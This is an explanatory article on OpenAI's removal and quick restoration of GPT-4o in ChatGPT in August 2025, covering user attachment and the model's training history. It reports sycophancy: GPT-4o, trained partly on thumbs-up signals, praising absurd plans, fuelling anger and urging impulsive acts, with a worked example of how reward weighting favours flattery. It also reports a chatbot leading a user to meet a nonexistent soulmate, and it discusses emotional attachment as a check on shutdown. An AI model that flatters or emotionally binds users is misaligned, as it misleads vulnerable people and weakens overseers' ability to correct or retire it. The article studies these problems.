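# The user backlash against OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025

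## What OpenAI removed and restored in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, an artificial intelligence model, and removed an older one, GPT-4o, from its chatbot, ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's standard model for more than a year. Some users had built their work around it, and others had come to treat it as a friend or partner. Many of them protested, partly through a social media campaign called #Keep4o. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and from 12 August every paying user could choose it again. OpenAI removed the model again in February 2026 and did not restore it.

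In August 2025 OpenAI deliberately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then gave way to user complaints about a day later, although it owned and ran the model and faced no technical obstacle to carrying out the removal. The reversal interested people who study the risks of advanced AI because it bears on the claim that dangerous AI is no great worry, since people can simply turn it off. That claim assumes that whoever can turn a system off will also be willing to, and will stand by the decision when users complain. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely successive GPT models treat vulnerable users, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern.

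The parallel is loose because OpenAI said in its release notes that it made the change to simplify the product, not to respond to danger. The episode therefore tests how firmly a company holds to an ordinary business decision.

### Models, access and removal

ChatGPT is a web and phone application in which people converse with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce replies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI offered several models in the application, and subscribers could switch between them in a menu called the model picker. The default model answers when the user has not chosen one. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that GPT-4o was the default for 451 days, from its release on 13 May 2024 until GPT-5 replaced it. Excluding the original ChatGPT model, as Wu does, no other model has been the default for as long.

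In a press briefing before GPT-5's launch, Altman called ChatGPT's model picker a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini gave little help, and many people stayed with the default and never tried anything newer. GPT-5 was supposed to make the choice unnecessary with a router, software that selects a model to answer each message. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), the router chose between a reasoning model and a faster model of lower quality. Goldman, drawing on OpenAI's technical documentation, listed five variants. GPT-5 was therefore a group of models behind a router, and two messages in the same conversation could go to models of quite different ability.

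Developers use OpenAI's models through the API, a paid interface that lets their own software send text to a model and receive a reply. The API is separate from ChatGPT, so a model can disappear from ChatGPT's picker and still run in the API. Developers can often request a snapshot, which is a fixed and dated version of a model, whereas OpenAI kept revising the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the two were not always the same. In March 2025, Wu notes, OpenAI said developers could also use the version then running in ChatGPT, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, but it never issued a dated snapshot of GPT-4o later than the one from November 2024.

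Both the application and the API run on a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's weights private, so users had no copy of their own to use instead. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI did release the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two days before GPT-5, for others to run on their own machines. A company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

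In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but did not shut it down. "Switching off" a model can mean either. Removal takes a model out of ChatGPT, so its users can no longer choose it, though it may still run elsewhere. Shutdown ends all public access, including access for developers. Neither destroys the weights, and the company can reverse either step as long as it keeps them. Restoration here means reversing a removal.

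Company statements and press reports use "retire" and "deprecate" for all of these changes. Strictly, to deprecate a software feature is to announce its future removal while it still works. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, did roughly that in 2025. It deprecated three of its Claude 3 models in May and shut off access two months later, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The loose usage has also led to mistakes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* describes the February 2026 removal as the end of API access to GPT-4o, but OpenAI stated in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that the removal was from ChatGPT and that the models remain available in the API.

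### The launch of 7 August

OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a live video stream. A thread on its community forum, *Release of GPT-5* (2025), gave the starting time as 17:00 UTC (10:00 in California) on Thursday 7 August. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) dates the change to "Aug 6-7" and collects posts from 6 August onward. But nobody can have lost GPT-4o through the launch on 6 August, because at 17:00 UTC on the 7th it was already 7 or 8 August in every time zone.

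During the stream, a presenter announced that OpenAI would be "deprecating all of our previous models" and proposed to give them a proper goodbye. To show that GPT-5 wrote better, she had both GPT-4o and GPT-5 write a eulogy for the earlier ChatGPT models, according to the machine-made transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*. She read from GPT-4o's text first, calling its opening a decent start and one of its lines "rather generic", then praised GPT-5's version for its rhythm and its feeling for the situation. Wu describes the scene more narrowly, as OpenAI asking GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, though in the transcript the presenter asks both models for a eulogy covering all the earlier ones. Wu counts the scene among the statements that later became part of the users' quarrel with the company.

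OpenAI formally announced the removals in a release note. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer Willison (2025) quoted its list of models that would be removed when GPT-5 launched: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. The 7 August entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, as currently published, describes the launch without this list. The announcement also said that existing conversations would open in a new model. Users would still see their earlier messages, but GPT-4o chats would continue in GPT-5, o3 chats in GPT-5 Thinking, and o3-pro chats in GPT-5 Pro.

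OpenAI gave ordinary users no advance notice. Willison, who follows such releases closely, called the removal a big surprise and noted that accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5. One customer, Dana (2025), wrote in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that customer support had confirmed to her in writing on 22 June that no existing model would be removed after the release of GPT-5. Her post is the only source for this claim, and a support agent's reply is weak evidence of company policy, but it suggests that the plan was not widely known even among people who had asked.

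Users lost GPT-4o at different times because its removal came with the gradual release of GPT-5. On Thursday 7 August, OpenAI described GPT-5 as "slowly rolling out" to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, with Enterprise and Edu to follow. The rollout took until Friday evening, according to BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade* (2025). Some users therefore lost GPT-4o on Thursday and others on Friday, and a few of those who lost it on Friday probably did so after Altman had promised to bring it back.

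The new system's router also failed on its first day. In an X post on 8 August, reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that this "autoswitcher" had been down for much of Thursday and that GPT-5 had seemed much less capable as a result. This makes the first complaints hard to interpret, because someone who wrote on Thursday evening that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o may have been missing the old model or talking to the weakest part of the new one. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the commentator Zvi lists several more faults of the launch, including tight temporary usage limits that people took to be permanent, and remarks that it is often unclear which version of GPT-5 a reaction is about.

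### The first concession and the return for Plus users

On Friday 8 August, Altman and colleagues held a question-and-answer session about GPT-5 on Reddit. The thread filled with complaints comparing its tone and performance unfavorably with GPT-4o's, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. A few minutes before noon, California time, Altman replied about GPT-4o, "we are going to bring it back for plus users". Willison recorded the comment six minutes after it appeared, which puts the first concession about 26 hours after the scheduled start of the launch stream. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025) gives the gap as less than 24 hours. Platformer dates Altman's promise to Sunday 10 August, two days after he made it.

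Altman made the same promise on X that day. In both places he limited it to subscribers to Plus, which cost $20 a month, and said OpenAI would watch how much people used the older model in deciding how long to keep it. He gave no date for its return. In another post on 8 August, he conceded that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though he thought GPT-5 was better in most ways. Both this realization and cancelled subscriptions may have contributed to the reversal.

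After Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, access returned slowly and unevenly. Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reported that the model was available again to Plus users over the weekend of 9 and 10 August, but they had to find the right setting first. According to BGR, users had to switch on "Show legacy models" in the general settings, then look for GPT-4o in a submenu of the picker. Dana, who was still waiting for access, reported that many Plus users, some of them in the Czech Republic, never saw the setting, and that on 9 August GPT-4o vanished again even for people who had turned it on. She could not have known how common this was, but her timeline is a useful record of what a subscriber saw on opening the application after reading Altman's promise.

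OpenAI kept adjusting the launch in the meantime. On 9 August it let users check which model had answered a message, and on 10 August Altman announced higher limits on the use of GPT-5's reasoning mode. His longest reflection on the affair came in a post, which *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (Tom's Guide, 2025) shows dated 11 August. He wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt different from, and stronger than, their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. In the same sentence, which Platformer quotes in full, he called it "a mistake" to suddenly deprecate models that users depended on in their workflows, but he did not say it was a mistake to want GPT-4o gone.

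### The return to the picker and the promise of notice

On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that "4o is back in the model picker for all paid users by default", and Altman posted the same words on X. Paying users no longer had to search the settings for it. A new switch, "Show additional models", brought back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 returned only for the Pro plan, at $200 a month, because running it takes so many specialised chips. Plus subscribers, who had been able to use GPT-4.5 before the launch, did not get it back.

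GPT-4o returned to the menu for paying users "by default", meaning that they could select it without changing their settings. GPT-5 still answered everyone who did not pick another model, so users now had to choose GPT-4o, which had previously been the default. The phrase "by default" has misled some later accounts. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o was again "a default option" for paying users, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* wrongly states that OpenAI restored it as their default model.

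Altman wrote in his post, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," a sentence that does not appear in the current release note. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a similar commitment the same week in an interview with The Verge. He said it was "a miss" not to keep offering GPT-4o, at least for an interim period. If the company ever did retire the model, he wanted to give people a "heads up" on when and how, as it already did in the API and on its enterprise plans. *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) also reported that ChatGPT would no longer drop all its existing models whenever a new one arrived.

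Neither man promised to keep GPT-4o or said how much notice users would get. Turley's comparison with the enterprise plans gives some idea of what a customer might have expected, since OpenAI had just given Enterprise and Edu customers 60 days with the older models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. Unlike the first removal, the second had a date that users knew beforehand. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February, 15 days later. Whether that was "plenty" of notice depends on what a person had been using the model for.

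### Who lost GPT-4o and who got it back

Accounts that speak of OpenAI taking GPT-4o away from "users" and then giving it back hide large differences between the plans.

| Users | After the launch (7–8 August) | From the weekend of 9–10 August | From 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Lost GPT-4o | No access | No access |
| Plus | Lost GPT-4o | Access through a setting, unevenly | In the picker |
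| Pro and Team | Access through a setting, according to BGR; at least one Team user reported none | As before | In the picker |
| Enterprise and Edu | Kept the older models, with a 60-day limit | As before | In the picker |
| Developers (API) | Kept GPT-4o | Kept GPT-4o | Kept GPT-4o |

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o for all users, but OpenAI never restored GPT-4o for free users, who were by far the largest group. SiliconANGLE reported about 5 million subscribers among some 700 million weekly users, but TechRadar gives the same figure for business plans alone, so the true total was probably higher. Even with 50 million subscribers, the restoration would have reached only about one in fourteen weekly users.

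The evidence conflicts on whether customers on the more expensive plans lost access to GPT-4o. BGR reported that OpenAI had told Pro, Team and Enterprise customers before the protest that they would keep older models behind a "legacy models" setting, and repeated in a later article, *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*, that they had had access from the start. If so, the concession of 8 August gave the $20 plan part of what the more expensive plans already had. But Lai reproduces a post from someone who had lost a companion named Solace and was "stuck on a teams account" with no access to GPT-4o. Some of the difference may be because people had to find the setting and turn it on. Lai's statement that OpenAI removed access "for most users" is safer than the common claim that everyone lost it.

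Developers never lost access to GPT-4o. Willison noted on 8 August that the API still offered the model and that OpenAI had announced no plan to withdraw it there. He thought a small but determined group of ChatGPT users might move to other chat applications that used the API. Anyone with the skill or money could do so from the start, although their ChatGPT history would not transfer automatically. Altman wrote the same day that API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours, but he was describing the scale of the GPT-5 launch, and the figure is not evidence that people had moved to the API for GPT-4o.

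## How GPT-4o became a model that users grew attached to

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so most of the people who lost it in August 2025 had never chosen it. By Wu's count, it spent 641 days in ChatGPT between its release and its second removal. Its long run as the default gave users time to become attached. Wu cites research by Skjuve and colleagues, who followed 25 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with it mostly grew gradually, through continued conversation.

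According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, all under the same name. Users who loved "4o" may therefore have grown attached to rather different versions of it.

### A human voice, and a memory

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o with advanced voice mode, a new way of speaking to ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a voice that sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious in a live demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

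Those reactions led OpenAI to study its users' emotional well-being for the first time. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. Voice made no difference, and on average the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already lonely may use ChatGPT more, but either way the result is evidence against the idea that the voice itself was the main cause of attachment.

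The written style probably mattered more, and OpenAI worked on it deliberately. Its Model Behavior team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and over several years had helped turn the chatbot from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. The update of 27 March 2025 continued that change. OpenAI described the new version as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative", and early testers thought it better understood what they meant but had not said, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users*. Paying users received it at once and free users over the following weeks.

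In the same month, Altman and other executives began to get puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The March update probably doesn't explain all of these emails, because it came out with only four days of the month left and some of the senders had probably been talking to an earlier version.

Two weeks later, on 10 April, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations, as well as the "saved memories" it already kept, which were mostly facts that the user had asked it to remember (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). Altman wrote that the change pointed toward "ai systems that get to know you over your life" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT*). The feature was at first limited to Plus and Pro accounts, according to a help page quoted by Willison (2025) in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new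 memory dossier*.

With this memory, someone who had confided in ChatGPT in March about a divorce did not have to explain it again in May. ChatGPT stored the memory separately from GPT-4o's weights, so it remained after OpenAI removed the model. But GPT-4o was the model people were using when a chatbot first remembered what they had told it, and many of them may have credited the model for that.

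### How a thumbs-up becomes part of the training

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on its users' preferences. People involved in the training told The Wall Street Journal, whose report To Vima republished, that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, in which ziyunli quotes an earlier Journal article at length, gives the method's internal name as "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way scored little better on its internal tests of science and reasoning, so the training apparently changed the model's manner more than its knowledge. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with large jumps in the number of daily users in 2024 and 2025.

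Some OpenAI staff had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020, Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned from a large body of text, and first trains it to imitate ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether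 it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

Thumbs-up ratings can't be used directly as a training signal, because during training the model keeps writing new answers that no user has seen. The usual solution, which OpenAI's post does not spell out, is to train a second model on past ratings to predict how likely a user is to approve of a new answer. This prediction is a number that can be included in the total score with the others.

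The prediction will tend to be higher for agreeable answers. Users rate an answer within seconds of reading it, and the answer is often about their own work, plans or feelings. Many asked because they could not judge the matter themselves, so they will struggle to notice when the praise is wrong. Agreement is pleasant immediately, but the harm from bad advice may only show months later, and hardly anyone returns to an old conversation to take back a thumbs-up.

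Suppose a user asks whether the first chapter of her novel is ready to send to literary agents. A frank answer is that the opening works but the middle drags and needs cutting. A flattering answer is that the chapter is extraordinary and she should send it today. The main reward, which here stands for accuracy and real helpfulness, favors the frank answer, while the thumbs-up prediction favors the flattering one.

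| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total score without the thumbs-up term | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Total score with it (60% main reward, 40% thumbs-up) | 0.68 | **0.72** |

Without the thumbs-up term, training makes the frank answer more likely. With it, the frank answer scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68 and the flattering one 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72, so training makes flattery more likely. The main reward still scores the frank answer 0.20 higher, but it now makes up only 60% of the total weight. With these numbers, the flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs-up term has more than a third of the weight. A modest adjustment can therefore have a large effect on behavior, and because training repeats the comparison over many prompts, the model learns a general habit of agreeing.

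### The update of April 2025

OpenAI's engineers prepared many candidate versions of GPT-4o for an update in April, with changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. They kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test to compare how a small share of users responded to each. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

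HH then went to the Model Behavior team for a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. They thought it felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and gave excessive praise. Three employees recalled that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone.

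None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations of HH measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec told its models to avoid it and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's release process also did not yet include research on emotional reliance or on models that mirror the user's mood. The company therefore had to weigh good scores and happy test users against the unease of a few experts. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

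OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon began to bait the model with absurd questions. When one asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a reply to another user, who had proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan genius and, by the user's account, also recommended putting $30,000 into it. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts.

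By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, as the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version for hundreds of millions of people, which took about 24 hours. HH had lasted about five days from the start of its release. On that occasion nobody organized to stop the change, and the loudest users wanted the new version gone.

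Just after the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In a longer post on 2 May, it named a specific change, an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Memory sometimes made the flattery worse, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

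The first post describes thumbs-up clicks as a regular part of how OpenAI trains its models, while the second describes them as new in the April update. OpenAI may have used the clicks in some weaker form before then. Even without them, GPT-4o could still have learned to flatter, because the company was already training it on users' choices between pairs of answers, and those choices can favor flattery for the same reasons.

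This may be why the rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to the March version, known internally as GG, and described its responses as "more balanced". But Altman, its chief executive, had posted that the "last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Journal also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. People who became close to GPT-4o in the late spring of 2025 were therefore using a version that Altman had criticized for flattery.

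This doesn't prove that flattery caused the attachment, because the model's tenure, style, memory and training all affected the same people during the same months, and no experiment has separated them. But the Model Behavior team had objected to HH, the version that users returned to most, because it was too eager to validate them and keep them talking. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who advises OpenAI on well-being, told the Journal that GPT-4o's sycophancy had "kept a lot of people glued to it".

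### What OpenAI changed in GPT-5

Researchers who spoke to Fortune (2025) after the rollback doubted that there was an easy fix and expected that a real solution would require companies to change how they develop and train their models. OpenAI did change the training for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical report published with the model, the company collected model responses to realistic conversations, scored each for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal. In the example of the novel, this amounts to subtracting points from the flattering answer. A deduction of more than 0.04 would give the frank answer the higher score again.

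OpenAI then compared the models on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery (lower scores are better). The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. GPT-5's standard chat model, which the system card calls gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the reasoning model scored 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the chat model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a model trained to do well on one sycophancy score is likely to do well on a similar one. Still, the drop is large enough that the models' behavior very likely changed.

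The evidence on emotional reliance is weaker. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But the system card included no measurement of emotional reliance. The company considered it hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. On 26 August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) claimed "meaningful improvements" in this area, again without a number. It also reported that poor responses in mental health emergencies were over 25% less common than with GPT-4o.

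OpenAI first published figures on emotional reliance on 27 October, after another update. It had built a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users showed signs of unhealthy attachment. The 15 August version of GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer in 50.7% of cases and the 3 October version in 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had chosen cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 50.7% figure does not mean that GPT-5 failed in half of all such conversations.

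OpenAI published no score for GPT-4o on that test. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who compared answers found 42% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, in a sample of 507. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the company's mental health tests. More importantly, the new model was the October version of GPT-5, so neither comparison shows whether the version released on 7 August handled emotional reliance any better than GPT-4o did. The MIT group that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier study found GPT-5 much improved in simulated mental health crises, but it still faltered when users spoke of feeling addicted to chatbots.

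### Why users called GPT-5 cold

In one of OpenAI's published examples of an improved answer, a user says that they prefer talking to AIs over real people. The model thanks them, then explains that it is there to add to the good things people give them and cannot replace those people. A clinician might approve of that reply, but someone who regarded GPT-4o as a partner could feel rejected by it. Half a year after the launch, users were still making this complaint about GPT-5.2, a later model, and partly blamed its added safeguards. One wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that every model can say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

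OpenAI took the complaint that GPT-5 was cold seriously as a commercial matter. In August it made the model warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and reported no rise in sycophancy on its internal tests. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* remarked that the company had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. In October, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, so he evidently thought that more than a few campaigners found it cold. A memo set the goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

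In a blind comparison, people found modest differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on personal subjects, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice. Each prompt went to both models. The raters noted some degree of sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's. They found GPT-4o's phrasing more human and GPT-5's more professional, and some thought GPT-5 missed the vulnerability behind a question. They also marked more than half of both models' responses as robotic.

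Overall, raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the rest tied. This is too weak to call a clear preference, as Surge AI does, because with 850 conversations a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if people had no preference. The study supports users' description of GPT-5's tone better than it supports the belief that most people would miss GPT-4o.

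### Did GPT-5 have less empathy?

Many users said the newer models had lost their empathy. Michael Keeman and Anastasia Keeman of Keido Labs, a research company in Liverpool, tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, with ten messages in each. Eight conversations concerned mental health, including panic attacks, grief and suicidal thoughts, and six concerned companionship, such as a lonely retiree's daily chats or a user's attempt at romance. The Keemans ran every script five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 responses. Another AI system then rated each response from 1 to 10 on six measures, using guidelines based on clinical practice.

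| Measure (average, out of 10) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |

Empathy here means recognizing, validating and reflecting the user's emotional state. The three models' empathy scores were almost the same, though GPT-4o scored slightly lower than the other two in the mental health scripts. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting that a user might be in danger, but it was more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In the panic attack script, for example, it scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with GPT-4o's 9.68.

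The averages hide some alarming moments. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In two of its five runs, GPT-4o failed to recognize the crisis at that stage. With only five runs per model, the difference (p = 0.036) does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0167 that the Keemans set for comparing pairs of models. But GPT-4o's crisis detection score also dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply as the lonely retiree grew more dependent on the chatbot, while GPT-5-mini's barely moved.

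If empathy stayed the same, the sense of loss needs another explanation. The Keemans suggest that GPT-4o was more erratic, and that people remember its occasional, strikingly sensitive replies better than a steady run of good ones. Their evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63), and o4-mini's varied most of all, yet it didn't attract a comparable following. The Keemans reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation. The study had no human users, so it could not test what people remember.

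There are also reasons to doubt the main result. All three models scored near the top of the scale for empathy, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Every model's instructions included "be warm", which may have reduced differences in the quality that users missed. The scripts could not react to what a model had written, and no model had months of shared history to draw on. The Keemans had no ratings from human experts to compare with the automatic ones, and the rating system belongs to Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded. They acknowledge most of these limits and plan to compare the ratings with those of psychologists.

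The choice of models is a more serious problem. OpenAI's system card names gpt-5-main, the standard chat model, as the successor to GPT-4o. The mini version of GPT-5 in the API is a small reasoning model, which the card lists as the successor to o4-mini. The study also identifies the older model only as "GPT-4o", which in the API ordinarily means a dated snapshot. Even the newest snapshot predates the March update and the versions that Altman called too sycophantic. The Keemans therefore probably compared an earlier GPT-4o with a model that was never meant to replace it. Surge AI compared ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o with the chat version of GPT-5, so the small and uncertain preference it found for GPT-4o is closer to what ChatGPT users experienced, although its raters were judging new conversations rather than reacting to the loss of a model.

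## How many users depended on GPT-4o, and in what way

People can prefer a model, build their work around it, become attached to it, or come to harm by relying on it. Accounts of the August protest often overlook these differences and treat everyone who wanted GPT-4o back as emotionally dependent on it. The differences matter for judging the removal because an equally good replacement would satisfy someone who merely preferred GPT-4o but do little for someone who regarded it as a partner.

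### Preference, work, attachment and harm

One user complained, in a post that Lai collected, that "ChatGPT 4o and o3 were so much more creative than GPT-5". This user was expressing a preference for the older models' output, missed both models equally, and would presumably have accepted any newer model that was as creative.

Another user had treated GPT-4o as "my partner in my creative business" and called its loss without notice "a huge blow". Lai calls this instrumental dependency, which means relying on a model because one has built work or routines around it. Such users had learned GPT-4o's quirks and worked out prompts that suited it. They would have to spend time doing this again even for a better model, but with enough notice they could do it before the old one disappeared.

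After a difficult divorce, a woman named Rae turned to ChatGPT for advice on diet, supplements and skincare. She fell in love with the character it played, whom she knew as Barry, according to a BBC report republished by The Star as *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026). Lai calls such a bond relational attachment. Another model could have answered Rae's skincare questions just as well, but she would not have accepted it as Barry. Her case also shows that attachment can grow out of practical use.

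People can be attached to a chatbot and live well, or be harmed by trusting one they would gladly give up. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a user named Small, whom ChatGPT twice sent to meet a soulmate who never came, once in Carpinteria, California, and once at a bookstore. When she confronted the chatbot, it replied, "I didn't just break your heart once." Small was hurt and angry, and her complaint was about ChatGPT rather than a particular model.

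Far worse outcomes have led to lawsuits. Cole (2026) reported in *Tell Everyone*, for instance, that Austin Gordon died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

The same person can belong in several of these categories. Someone may write with GPT-4o all day and confide in it at night, and the writing may help them while the confiding harms them. A single count of "dependent users" would not show this difference.

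### What OpenAI and MIT measured before the removal

The most detailed measurements come from OpenAI's research with MIT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used 25 automatic classifiers to analyze more than 3 million conversations, which no human read. Each classifier uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user expresses affection for the chatbot or distress when it is unavailable.

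The researchers compared a random sample of advanced voice mode users with a group of "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Even in this group, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

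In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups also answered a short survey. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. They also answered questions about whether they would be upset if they lost access to ChatGPT for a time, or if its "personality" changed significantly. Both groups seemed sensitive to such changes, the power users slightly more so. Nine months before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI therefore had some evidence that changing ChatGPT's personality could upset users, although the survey could not show how strongly they would react.

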